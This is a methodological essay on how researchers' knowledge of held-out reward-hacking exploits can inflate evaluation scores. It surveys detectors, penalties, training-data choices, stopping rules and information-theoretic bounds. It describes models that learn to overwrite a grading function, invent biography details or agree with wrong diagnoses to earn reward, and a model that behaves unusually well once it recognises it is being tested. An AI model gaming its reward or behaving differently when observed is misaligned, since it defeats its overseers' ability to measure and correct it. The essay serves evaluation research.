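A small invented example shows how a score can rise while protection stays the same. Twenty exploit families are absent from training, and four of them form the test. A general method blocks 40% of attempts in every family. The budget also allows five specific fixes, each of which blocks one family completely. Whichever families receive the fixes, the average over all twenty is

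(5 × 100% + 15 × 40%) / 20 = 55%.

A blind designer knows the twenty families but not which four are in the test, and picks five at random to fix. On average, 5 × 4/20 = 1 of those five is a tested family, so the expected test score is (100% + 3 × 40%) / 4 = 55%, which matches the true average. An informed designer fixes the four tested families and one other, and scores 100%.

| Share of attempts blocked | Blind designer (expected) | Informed designer |
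|---|---|---|
| Four tested families | 55% | 100% |
| Sixteen untested families | 55% | 43.75% |
| All twenty | 55% | 55% |
| A family outside the twenty | 40% | 40% |

The blind designer's score is right only on average. There is a 28% chance that none of the fixes covers a tested family, which gives a score of 40%, and about a 0.1% chance of scoring 100%. The informed designer scores 100% every time, so repeating the test would only confirm that score.

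Partial knowledge of the test is enough to bias it. Moving one fix from an untested family to a tested one raises the test score by 15 points but doesn't change the average over all twenty families. A designer who vaguely remembers two of the tested families, and fixes those two but no other tested families, scores 70% on the test.

The bias can also rank methods in the wrong order. Suppose another team has a better general method, which blocks 60% of attempts, and works with the same five fixes but no knowledge of the test. Its expected score is 70%, both across the twenty families and on the test, so it will usually score lower than the informed designer's weaker method. Comparing each method with an untreated model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the designer's knowledge doesn't affect the untreated model.

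The example assumes that a fix does nothing for neighbouring families. Real fixes often help with related exploits, which would narrow the gap, so the example doesn't show how large the bias gets in practice. The last row of the table applies to the blind designer too, because no fix targets an exploit that is missing from the list, and only the general method's 40% remains. Not knowing which families are in the test makes the score fair for listed exploits, but not for those nobody has listed.

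### Developer-aware generalization

François Chollet, who created ARC, distinguished two kinds of generalization in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). System-centric generalization is a system's ability to handle situations it hasn't encountered itself, regardless of what knowledge the developer built in. Developer-aware generalization, which the informed designer's score fails to measure, treats the developer as part of the system and so counts only situations that the developer hasn't encountered either.

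Chollet was writing about tests of intelligence. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Its author had worked out how to solve such puzzles and written the solution into the program, so in Chollet's view the intelligence on display was the author's. Chollet similarly criticized collections of many tasks, such as the language benchmark GLUE. Adding more tasks doesn't help if developers know them all in advance and can prepare for each one. The tasks should be new to both the system and its developers.

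*ARC-AGI-3* counts it as overfitting when someone who knows the public games builds or configures the software around a model and then tests the model on those games, even if that person tries to ignore what they know. The official leaderboard never reports scores on the public games, because nobody can make sure that designers haven't used them.

By these definitions, an ordinary held-out exploit test measures system-centric generalization, since the model hasn't trained on the held-out families but its designers may know them well. A claim about exploits nobody has thought of is a claim about developer-aware generalization. The distinction matters here because designers can only build in defences against exploits they have thought of, so the model has to cope with new ones without their help. This reason is more practical than Chollet's, since it makes no difference to a user whether the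 model or its designers deserve the credit for blocking an exploit.

Given the public catalogues, few specialists could pass a strict version of Chollet's requirement on any common exploit family.

### Designers are supposed to know the threats

An engineer could fairly object that this reasoning seems to favor ignorance of exploits. Developers need to know about exploits to guard against them, and a developer who knows of twenty and declines to block them is negligent.

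Whiteson and colleagues call it fitting when a method is adapted to work better in the conditions it is meant for and worse in others. They call it overfitting when the method is adapted to do better on the test and worse in the conditions it is meant for. If a developer aims to stop four particular exploits, fixing those four is fitting, and 100% is an accurate measure of success. If the aim is to stop exploits in general and the four are only a sample, the same fixes are overfitting. So whether the designer's knowledge is a problem depends on what the developer claims about the result. In the example of the twenty families, the informed designer's model blocks 55% of attempts overall, which is no worse than the blind designer's, so users lose nothing from the designer's knowledge.

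The engineer could add that studying known exploits is the best way to learn to stop unknown ones. This is often true, and the experiment by Ai and colleagues partly supports it. One of their three systems, CORAL-1, gained 0.129 on the original test from reading the evaluator and kept 0.066 of that gain on new kinds of case, so its agent had apparently learned something general. The other two systems gained 0.081 and 0.070 on the original test but did slightly worse than before on new kinds of case.

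On the original test alone, all three systems appeared to have improved. The researchers could tell them apart only because they also had cases that the agents had never seen. Similarly, a team that studies the known exploits closely may produce a better general method, a set of narrow fixes, or some of each, and its score on those exploits can't show which. The team should use everything it knows to build the defence. To support a claim about unknown exploits, it also needs a test on exploits it didn't know about, which is the main argument for keeping some exploits secret.

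## How losses, data mixtures and stopping rules can be fitted to known exploits

Knowledge of the held-out exploits can affect what a team penalizes, what it trains on and when it stops, even before it sees any held-out scores. Readers have a fair chance of spotting this influence in the wording of a penalty, which often appears in an appendix. It is harder to spot in the length of a training run, which is reported only as a number that the team could have chosen for many reasons.

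### Losses, penalties and prompts

Training adjusts a model to reduce a quantity called the loss, and in reinforcement learning this mostly means raising the reward. A penalty for reward hacking changes the reward to

*R*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) − λ*D*(*x*),

where *x* is the model's attempt at a task, *r*(*x*) is the ordinary task reward, *D*(*x*) is the output of a detector, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the simplest case, *D*(*x*) is 1 if the detector flags the attempt as a hack and 0 if it doesn't.

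Someone has to define hacking for the detector, using a rule, a prompt for a judge model or a set of labelled examples. Most of what the designers know about exploits enters the reward through this definition.

In an ordinary held-out test, the training tasks don't expose the held-out exploit, so the detector can't flag it during training. The detector's effect on the test result depends on which related behaviour it does flag. Suppose the held-out exploit is overwriting the function that grades a program. A detector that looks for programs with the visible test answers copied into them would penalize nothing similar. One that looks for programs interfering with any part of the grader would penalize related behaviour in the training tasks, and might discourage the held-out exploit too. Both definitions are reasonable, but a designer who knows what is in the test has an extra reason to choose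 the broader one.

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) give an unusually complete account of how researchers write a detector for an exploit they know. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems and told it in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. A correct solution earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned half a point.

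Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. After 200 training steps (each an update based on 256 attempts) with no intervention, it hacked on about 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem but also overwrote the function. The researchers then tried several detectors, with three runs for each setting. They used each detector either to impose a 3-point penalty on flagged attempts or to exclude those attempts from the update.

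| Detector | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth (the real tests) | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Ground truth, made 90% accurate | 15% hacking on average; one run learned to hack | Less protection than the penalty |
| Probe | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
| Judge model | Some protection, with worse coding | Two runs learned to hack, with worse coding |

The probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, worked better as a penalty than the 90% accurate detector, although it was only 80% accurate during training. But the researchers had trained it on responses from models that had already learned to hack, with run_tests() as one of the loopholes. The first example of hacking in the prompt for the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was overwriting the evaluation function. The prompt also described functions that only print results and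 functions that contain only "pass" or "return", which the hacking models had written. The researchers chose this prompt after trying a few versions on labelled examples.

This was a sensible way to compare interventions against a known hack. The study trained and tested on a single loophole, changing only the function's name for the test, so it had no held-out exploit family to compromise. But it shows how easily knowledge of an exploit gets into a detector's wording and examples. If a team had written the same prompt while holding test overwriting out of training, its score on that exploit would have been poor evidence of performance on exploits the prompt didn't mention.

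### Taking the exploit out of the detector

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a later study by the same researchers (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), removed much of this knowledge. The new judge prompt described hacking in general terms, and the researchers wrote a separate description of each task that was meant not to reveal its flaw. At least one description still gave a strong hint. In that task, the model gave medical advice and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and the researchers told the judge that the evaluator gave some credit for matching "the user's framing".

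They also compared a probe trained on hacks from the coding task with a general probe trained on other datasets, mainly of deception and sycophancy. The first scored 0.98 at recognizing the coding hacks and the second scored 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers penalized whatever the general probe flagged, models in most runs still learned to hack. Penalizing what the exploit-trained probe flagged suppressed hacking, even in runs with a different data order from the runs its examples came from. Knowledge of the exploit may not explain the whole difference, because easier problems reduce hacking by themselves. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers tested the exploit-trained probe on an easier set of problems, some of which were already in its training data.

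A designer can also use knowledge of an exploit to choose a threshold. The general probes returned a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers had to decide how high a score had to be for an attempt to count as a hack.

| Task | Threshold | Hacks caught | Other responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.85 | 13% | 1% |
| Coding | 0.48 | 51% | 10% |
| Coding | 0.29 | 88% | 40% |
| Medical advice | 0.98 | 18% | 10% |
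| Medical advice | 0.93 | 75% | 48% |

Wong and colleagues set the thresholds for coding on the probe's own data, which contained no coding hacks, but used labelled examples from the medical task to set the threshold for medical advice. Lowering that threshold from 0.98 to 0.93 quadrupled the share of hacks caught, and they would have had little reason to pick 0.93 without those examples. The lower threshold, easier questions and a switch from penalties to screening together cut hacking by 22 percentage points, whereas the original settings had made no difference. The researchers disclosed how they chose the threshold and suggested that they could have used the false-alarm rate in the first 15 to 20 steps instead.

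The right size for λ depends on the exploit as well. In the coding task, a successful hack earns 3.5 points before any penalty and a wrong answer earns 0.5. If the detector catches a share *q* of hacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of other attempts, hacking pays less than giving a wrong answer when

3.5 − λ*q* < 0.5 − λ*f*, which means λ > 3/(*q* − *f*).

At the three coding thresholds in the table, λ would have to exceed about 25, 7 and 6. *Steering RL Training* includes a simpler calculation, which leaves out false alarms, for a run that learned to hack despite a 90% accurate detector. With a penalty of 3, the average hack still earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, more than a wrong answer did. A penalty of 4 would have lowered this to −0.1.

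Making λ very large doesn't solve the problem. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubled its weight, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. A designer therefore wants the smallest λ that works. To choose it, they need some idea of how well the detector catches the exploits that concern them, or the related behaviour that appears in training. If they have the held-out exploits in mind, they may choose a λ that suits those exploits but is too small for others.

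Even a perfectly accurate detector catches only what its definition covers. In the 2026 study, the ground-truth detector counted an attempt as a hack only if the model overwrote the test function and also failed the real tests. Attempts that overwrote the function but solved the problem stayed in the training data. The model therefore kept learning to overwrite the function, and hacking emerged in four of ten runs with ground-truth screening. Someone who knew this exploit well could define every overwrite as a hack, but no one can make that correction for an exploit that nobody has thought of.

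### Prompts that name the flaw

In inoculation prompting, developers request the hack during training and later drop the request, hoping that the model will hack only when asked. *Steering RL Training* compares several wordings. One told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests, while another invited it to look for loopholes without naming any. A third explained that the model could supply its own version of the evaluation function and get full marks. Adding this explanation to the instruction to pass the tests gave the best protection of any prompt, but also the largest loss of coding performance. Results varied widely between runs, and some models learned to hack almost completely despite the inoculation.

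The prompt that worked best described the loophole, so only someone who knew the loophole could write it. The researchers acknowledged that defining the loophole gives up much of the method's ability to generalize. If a team described a held-out exploit this way in its training prompts, a careful reader would notice. The reader would be less likely to object to a prompt about "weaknesses in the code that checks your work", although the designer might have chosen those words because they knew about the exploit.

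The 2026 conference versions broadened the study, but the researchers again built all the tasks and so knew each exploit when they designed the interventions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an abstract for the ICLR conference, covers the coding and medical tasks. It reports that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without loopholes, with no significant increase in hacking. The abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, for the ICML conference, adds a task in which the model writes short biographies and can earn more reward by inventing details. It reports that hacking fell "from 70-100% to 0%" on the medical and biography tasks. The full version from November 2026 makes a more cautious claim. It reports that some interventions brought hacking down to its level before training,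 but that none eliminated it without affecting performance.

They did check whether lessons from the coding task helped with the other two tasks. On biographies, an improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9. That probe caught 68% of hacks in examples from the task but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Two changes that helped with coding, using easier data and screening instead of penalties, made the biography probe slightly less effective. If choices that suit one exploit can be wrong for another, a designer who knows which exploit is in the test has an advantage.

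A reader who suspects that a team fitted its detector to the test can look for parts of the detector's definition of reward hacking that have no use in training. For example, a judge prompt that describes overwriting an evaluation function is odd if no training task lets the model overwrite one. The absence of such a description is weaker evidence that the team did not fit the detector, because papers seldom include the prompts that a team considered and dropped.

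### Data mixtures

A data mixture is the kinds of training examples a team uses and the proportion of each. Suppose a team holds out test overwriting and writes examples of good conduct under the heading "tampering with graders". In one, the model could edit a log of its test results but leaves it alone. In another, it could lengthen a time limit but reports the problem instead. None of the examples involves overwriting a test function, but they teach a closely related lesson. If the held-out exploit had been agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the team might have written far fewer examples about graders and more about disagreeing politely.

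*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on how trained systems generalize, describes a network that learns to recognize forks from examples with three and five tines (prongs). A fork with four tines is new to the network, but it falls between the training examples. A fork with six tines falls outside their range, and the network is more likely to get it wrong. A designer who knows that the test will use four tines can make sure to include three and five in training. A good score on that test would then be weak evidence that the network can recognize forks with six tines.

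The essay recommends this kind of coverage to make AI systems safer. It proposes generating many varied training scenarios around the decisions that worry developers most, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of the developer's control. This is good advice for building a system, because failure would be worst in those cases. But researchers are likely to base their held-out tests on the same worries, and the tests will then be only slight variations on the training scenarios.

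A team can also fit the proportions of its training data to the test. If it would otherwise have given ten categories equal shares, it might raise grader tampering from 10% to 20% because it knows the test includes such hacks. Even if its paper reports the 20% accurately, readers can't tell whether the team chose that share because such hacks are common in practice or because they were in the test.

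Adding a broad category doesn't always help. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model, to follow a short constitution of five rules, including "Never Game an Evaluation". They used invented documents about the rules, sample answers that followed them, and reinforcement learning with a judge. The trained models hacked less on School of Reward Hacks, a set of prompts that reveal a flawed grading rule, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful". But they hacked about as often as the original model on Impossible-SWEbench, where the tests contradict the programming task, so an honest solution can't pass.

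The rule covers both kinds of cheating, but the training affected only one. A designer who adds a broad category with a particular test in mind may therefore gain nothing. They may need examples that resemble the test more closely to change the score, and readers can recognize those more easily.

In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests and found that the models trained on the constitution learned to do so more slowly. When they repeated the constitution training without its rule against harm, the slowdown was about the same, so that rule was not responsible. A team could run a similar check by leaving out the category closest to its held-out exploits and training again. If the score hardly changed, the category could not have inflated it much. If hacking rose sharply, that would show how much the result depended on the category, though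 it wouldn't prove that the team had written the category for the test.

### A tailored set of completions

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, report a small change of this kind and its results. They reduced hacking by steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. To find a useful direction in those activations, they took 108 sentences in which Qwen3.5-27B committed to a hack in a coding task and optimized a vector to make these sentences less likely and six alternatives more likely. In the alternatives, the model declined to hack and said it would honestly submit its best attempt.

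They then applied the method to School of Reward Hacks, whose prompts mostly ask for ordinary writing. References to submitting an attempt made no sense for these prompts, so they wrote six shorter alternatives that only declined to hack, and fitted new vectors. They also reserved 91 of the 400 examples for choosing the steering thresholds and tested on the other 309. The table compares settings that produced unusable answers equally often. Capping changes an activation only when it passes a threshold, while adding shifts every activation.

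| Steering method | Completions | Hacking | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42% | 4% |
| Capping | Written for coding | 34% | 3% |
| Capping | Tailored to the new domain | 23% | 3% |
| Adding | Written for coding | 23% | 11% |
| Adding | Tailored to the new domain | 6% | 11% |

When the completions were tailored, hacking fell by a further 11 points with capping and 17 with adding. This doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the domain, because the tailored vectors were also applied at greater strength. Meek and colleagues also say they found that the tailored completions worked better, so they may have chosen them after seeing some results, which would be score feedback. The vectors fitted to coding lowered hacking even without tailoring, so much of the method transferred.

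To their credit, Meek and colleagues made this comparison possible by printing both sets of completions, explaining why they had changed them, and reporting results for each. They also set the thresholds on 91 reserved examples rather than on the 309 they used for testing. But all 400 examples came from the same dataset, so the test score is for a domain to which they had adapted the method. The untailored vectors are a better guide to performance in unfamiliar domains, although even their thresholds came from the new examples.

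The difference may not be the same size in training, where designers control a model's activations less directly. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu (2026) found that building a penalty into the training signal suppressed hacking more robustly than steering during generation.

### Easier problems and familiar-looking scenarios

A data mixture can be fitted to a held-out exploit without containing any examples about hacking. Wong and colleagues trained models with no detector on coding problems of different difficulty. On the standard set, of which the model could initially solve about 20%, every run learned to hack. On an easier set, of which it could solve 49%, only 60% of runs did, probably because honest attempts earned rewards more often. A designer who knows that models use the held-out exploit mainly when they can't solve the problem could therefore add easier problems and truthfully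 explain that they help the model learn. But easier data did not help the biography probe, so this choice would not protect equally against every exploit.

Training on scenarios that resemble a test may also teach the model to recognize the test. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's system card for that model, a report on its abilities and safety. The model recognized many of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests of some kind and "would generally behave unusually well" afterward. In the system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activations also largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

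Training data that resembled the tests could produce this pattern, but so could a more capable model's general knowledge of what AI tests look like. Recognition by itself is therefore not evidence that anyone wrote training data with the tests in mind. A developer could check whether the data contributed by removing the examples that most resemble the tests, training again, and seeing whether the model recognises the tests less often and behaves worse on them.

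### Stopping rules

A stopping rule determines when training ends, which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) a team keeps, or when work on a method ends. Simmons and colleagues showed that psychologists can produce false positives by checking their results repeatedly and stopping when the results look favorable. A training team that knows roughly when the held-out exploit tends to appear can stop before then, without checking the held-out results.

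Published work often reports when hacking begins. In *Steering RL Training*, models began to hack after about 80 to 100 steps. Wong and colleagues found that hacking appeared much earlier in the biography task than in coding. EleutherAI's Qwen models were slow to hack, which shows that timing also depends on the model.

Suppose that, without a countermeasure, a model starts using the exploits in its training tasks after about 90 steps and the held-out exploit, which takes more skill, after about 160. A team trains the model with its countermeasure for 120 steps, which is long enough to show that the countermeasure reduces the familiar hacks. The model doesn't use the held-out exploit, but it wouldn't have used it by step 120 without the countermeasure either. Readers can see this only if the paper also reports results for the untreated model at step 120.

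The comparison can fail when a countermeasure delays hacking without preventing it. This is easiest to see in a different kind of held-out test, where researchers develop a countermeasure without the exploit and then apply it in a new training run on tasks that expose the exploit. Suppose hacking normally begins at step 90 in these tasks and the countermeasure delays it by 70 steps, which is about the delay Wong and colleagues found on their easier problems.

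| Training stops at | Without the countermeasure | With the countermeasure | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 75 | No hacking | No hacking | No difference |
| Step 150 | Hacking | No hacking | Complete success |
| Step 200 | Hacking | Hacking | Failure |

Stopping anywhere between steps 90 and 160 makes the countermeasure look completely successful. The designer could find this window without running the test, using a published estimate of when the exploit normally appears and a guess that the countermeasure delays it. Stopping at step 150 is also easy to defend, since it takes a quarter less compute than stopping at step 200.

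Wong and colleagues checked whether their easier problems had only delayed hacking. They extended all the runs on those problems from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change in hacking, so the easier problems had apparently kept some runs from learning to hack at all. Cost kept them from extending their other runs. In general, they chose the number of steps by observing when behaviour settled, and they made the coding runs long to put their detectors under pressure rather than stopping early for a clean score.

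Their two studies suggest that run length can matter. Ground-truth screening looked successful in the 2025 study's three 200-step runs, although the researchers noticed hacking rising slowly. In the 2026 study, four of ten 400-step runs learned to hack. The longer training may explain the difference, but so may luck. If each run has a 40% chance of learning to hack, three runs will all avoid it 22% of the time.

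Other failures can appear late in training. In one run with a progressive penalty, the model's answers became useless at around step 250, which a 200-step experiment would have missed. In another run, hacking never appeared, but the model's activations changed throughout training, and by the end the probe caught only 48% of known hacks, down from 89%. A team that stopped because it saw no hacking would have kept a model in which any later hacks would have been harder to detect.

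### Which checkpoint, and when the method is finished

Teams often save checkpoints during a run and keep the one that performs best on the intended task. Whether this rule favours hacking depends on the exploit. In the coding task, models that learned to hack became worse at solving problems honestly, so the rule would tend to select a checkpoint from before the hacking began. In the biography task, it would favour models that invented details. Wong and colleagues measured performance there as a combined score for detail, accuracy and writing quality. The score rose from 0.96 before training to 1.46 in models that had learned to invent details, compared with 1.25 in the models that their best judge had kept from hacking.

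A designer who knew that test overwriting was held out could adopt the usual rule with confidence. One who knew that invented details were held out might instead use the last checkpoint, or one chosen for accuracy alone. Either choice would take one sentence to report and would seem unremarkable. Hacking may also subside and return during training, as the title of Wu's paper suggests, and a checkpoint saved while hacking was low would look better than the run as a whole.

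A team's decision to stop developing a method can depend on the test in the same way. Before running the held-out test, the team can go through the held-out exploits and ask whether its method would block each one. If it expects any to succeed, it adds another penalty or category of training examples, and it stops once it expects the method to block them all. The team hasn't seen any scores, but it has optimized the method against its own predictions of them. With a different list of exploits, it might have stopped earlier or later.

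Such predictions can be badly wrong, which limits the bias. In *Steering RL Training*, the researchers revised their judge's prompt using examples of the hack they wanted to catch. The final version was 67% accurate at identifying hacks in those examples but only about 50% accurate during training. Designers who only imagine how a method will perform probably do worse. But if their predictions are even slightly better than chance, they can still influence the result, because the designers will stop working a little more often when the method happens to suit the test.

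Papers contain almost no evidence of this choice. A paper describes the finished method, and perhaps the number of training runs, but not what the team would have added if it had been worried about something else. Readers can learn more when researchers say what ended the tuning. Wong and colleagues, for example, adjusted settings such as the learning rate to improve coding performance, then froze them for every task and intervention, so they could not have adjusted them later to suit the medical or biography exploits. They could still choose the detectors, thresholds and problem difficulty.

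## How large the bias can be

The size of the bias, or the optimism of a result, is the held-out score minus the score the same method would get on exploits its designers didn't know. Nobody seems to have measured it directly for countermeasures against reward hacking. But information theory sets an upper limit on it, which depends on how much the finished method reveals about the test and how many exploit families the test contains.

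### Information that the method carries about the test

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a team's held-out set could have been any of 16 equally likely sets, and an outsider who studies the finished method can narrow these down to two. The number of possibilities has halved three times, so the method carries three bits of information about the held-out set. If the outsider can't rule anything out, the method carries none. The formulas below use nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

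Designers' knowledge of the test can bias its results only if that knowledge influences the method. The method also can't contain more information about the test than its designers had. If they know only whether the test includes overwriting a grading function, they can pass on at most one bit.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used mutual information to limit the bias in exploratory data analysis. In their model, an analyst looks at a dataset, chooses one of many possible estimates and reports it. If each estimate is an average over *n* independent observations, the reported value will on average differ from the true one by at most

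σ√(2*I*/*n*),

where *I* is the information in nats that the choice carries about the estimates, and σ reflects how widely single observations vary. Russo and Zou offered this as "a quantitative measure of researcher degrees of freedom". Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to any procedure that takes in a dataset and returns a model. Their bound is √(2σ²*I*/*n*), which is the same expression, with *I* now the information that the model carries about the dataset. For scores between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2 is always large enough.

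The proof compares the real situation with a hypothetical one in which the same model is scored on a fresh dataset from the same source. The model's average score on fresh data is its true score. The only difference is that in the real situation the model depends on the dataset, and mutual information measures this dependence. A little dependence can shift the average of a bounded score only slightly, and even less when each score is an average over many independent observations.

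The proof holds however the model came to depend on the data, whether an algorithm fitted the data or a researcher read a list of the exploits. The bound therefore applies to leakage through the researcher if the "dataset" is the set of *n* held-out exploit families and the "model" is the finished countermeasure. Averaged over the tests that might have been chosen, optimism is at most √(2σ²*I*/*n*).

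Xu and Raginsky also point out that a choice among *k* options carries at most ln *k* nats of information. Suppose a team has settled everything except three yes-or-no decisions: whether the detector covers all interference with the grader, whether to add examples about graders, and whether to stop training early. That leaves eight possible methods, so the team's choice carries at most three bits, or 2.08 nats, however much the team knows about the test.

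### Why *n* counts families

Suppose a held-out test has four exploit families with 100 prompts each. The bound requires independent units, but prompts from the same family aren't independent. A model that has learned not to overwrite the grading function on one prompt will probably not overwrite it on the other 99.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to safety tests. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one. In the example with four families of 100 prompts, the same correlation would leave about 37 effective prompts out of 400, and a correlation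 of 0.5 would leave 8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that if the correlation is perfect, each cluster counts as a single observation, so the four families would give an effective sample size of 4.

For leakage through the researcher, the number of families is a safer choice than the value between 4 and 400 that this might suggest. The theorem requires σ to be large enough for every method the team could have built, including one that completely blocks some families and does nothing about the others. The correlation within families is perfect for such a method, and a designer who knows which families are in the test is well placed to build it.

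Real tests contain few families. EleutherAI held out 13 exploit types in djinn. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four datasets and tested whether hacking spread to four held-out ones, where the hacking rate rose by a factor of 2.6. The table gives the largest possible average optimism for scores between 0 and 1.

| Information in the method | 4 families | 13 families | 400 independent units |
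|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 3 bits | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 10 bits | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

With three bits of information, a score on 13 families could be up to 28 percentage points too high on average. Someone who wrongly counted 400 prompts as independent would put the limit at 5 points.

The formula also gives the least information about the test that a method must carry to produce an average optimism of Δ, which is 2*n*Δ² nats. For a 10-point optimism, this is about 11.5 bits with 400 independent units, but less than 0.4 bits with 13 families. In principle, a single design choice slightly influenced by knowledge of the test could account for a 10-point improvement on a test the size of djinn's.

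### A ceiling, not an estimate

The actual optimism may be far lower than the bound. Russo and Zou describe a case where the bound is nearly exact, in which an analyst reports the largest of many independent estimates that differ only by noise. A designer in the same position would have many methods that are equally good overall, and would use everything they knew to pick the one that happened to suit the tested families.

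Designers rarely use information so efficiently. Russo and Zou also consider an analyst who picks the most variable of several measurements and reports its mean. The choice depends heavily on the data, but it causes no bias if the data are normally distributed, because the variances carry no information about the errors in the means. The team that fixed its logs after reading about a held-out exploit is a similar case.

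The bias also shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest. In a simulation with 1,000 estimates, Russo and Zou gradually raised the true value of one of them. The analyst's choice became more predictable, so it carried less information about the noise, and the bias fell. Similarly, if one penalty works much better than the others against every kind of exploit, a team will choose it whichever exploits are in the test.

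The bound limits errors in both directions, so the held-out score may also be too low. A team that misjudges which design will suit the test may lower its score. In the earlier example of twenty exploit families, the informed designer's fixes carried about 10 bits of information about which four were in the test. The bound was therefore 0.93, roughly twice the actual overestimate of 0.45.

The ceiling could also be too low, because exploit families with different names may share a flaw and therefore not be independent. If 13 families behave like six independent ones, the ceiling for three bits rises from 0.28 to 0.42. The bound applies only to differences between the tested families and others from the same source. If a team draws its test from a published catalogue, the bound covers the rest of the catalogue but not exploits that nobody has listed.

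Chance adds a separate error. Xu and Raginsky give a similar bound on the average size of the error in either direction. For four families, the bound is 0.29 even when the method carries no information about the test. Chance is as likely to make a method look worse as better, whereas leakage will usually make it look better. The usual error bars don't capture either error well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the standard formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. When questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. Even a correct interval would not account for leakage, because it is calculated from results on exploits that the designers knew.

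### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Inspecting a finished method doesn't reveal how much information it carries about a test. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) proposed measuring the length of the instructions needed to reproduce the method, which a reader can count.

The instructions are for an imaginary referee who knows everything that people knew about machine learning when the test set was created, and nothing discovered since. If the shortest adequate instructions are *k* bits long, then with high probability the score on a test of *N* items is off by at most a constant times √(*k*/*N*), because only about 2<sup>*k*</sup> methods have instructions that short. The referee's way of reading instructions doesn't depend on the test, so the list of possible methods was fixed before anyone drew the test items. At worst, a researcher picks the method on that list whose score is most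 inflated by chance.

Arora and Zhang tried this on ResNet-152, an image classifier. Given five guesses per image, it had an error rate of 4.49% on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. They estimated that a description would take 426 bits if the referee already knew AlexNet, an earlier classifier developed on older data. This put the true error rate at no more than 7.39%. With stricter counting and a referee who didn't know AlexNet, the description grew to 1,032 bits and the limit rose to 9.49%.

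Their rule about newer techniques is especially relevant to leakage through the researcher. The instruction "train with momentum 0.9" is acceptable because the technique is older than ImageNet. "Use batch normalization" is not, because researchers invented it after the test set existed, so the researcher has to spell out the formula, which takes about 100 bits. Batch normalization may have become popular partly because it did well on such tests, so someone who adopts it may be using information about a test they have never run. A judge prompt for reward hacking could spread in the same way, if teams copied it because it had worked on well-known exploits.

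Applying the razor to a countermeasure means counting the bits needed to describe it to an expert who knew the whole literature on reward hacking, including the exploit catalogues, on the day the team chose its held-out families, but who doesn't know which families it chose. A rule that subtracts 3 points for every flagged hack would take few bits. A judge prompt written after that day would have to be included in full, so a 300-word prompt would take 3,000 bits at Arora and Zhang's rate of 10 bits per word.

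This makes the numerical bound useless for small tests. If the entire description is counted as information about the test, and a further allowance for confidence is left out, the information bound limits the error to √(*k* ln 2/(2*N*)), where *k* is the description's length in bits and *N* is the number of families. For 13 families, a description of about 37 bits, which is less than four words, raises this limit to 1, where it no longer excludes any possible error.

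The razor is more useful for identifying which parts of a method to suspect. If a team can refer the expert to a prompt published before the split, or to its own code dated before the split, that part adds almost nothing to the description and can't have been fitted to the test. Only the parts that the team has to explain could have been fitted to it. This assumes that the team drew its held-out families at random. If it held out the best-known exploits, the expert could guess them, and even a very short description might be fitted to the test.

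### What passing the test is worth

A team can also use a held-out test as a filter, keeping methods that pass and discarding those that fail. In 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that this is much safer than training on the test. His argument was about producing an aligned AI, one with the goals its developers intended, but it applies equally to countermeasures against reward hacking.

Suppose 10% of a team's ideas work, and the test is right 90% of the time for both good and bad ideas. Of 1,000 ideas, 100 work, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 that don't work, 90 also pass. If the team picks ideas at random, tests each one after training and keeps the first that passes, that idea has a 50% chance of working. If the team instead trains every model to pass the test, and bad models can learn to pass without becoming good, then passing is almost no evidence that the idea works, and the chance stays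 near 10%.

MacDermott compared this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. The test works if you stop strangers on the street, but not if you first put up a poster that announces the sentence and offers a prize, because people who don't speak French will look up the translation.

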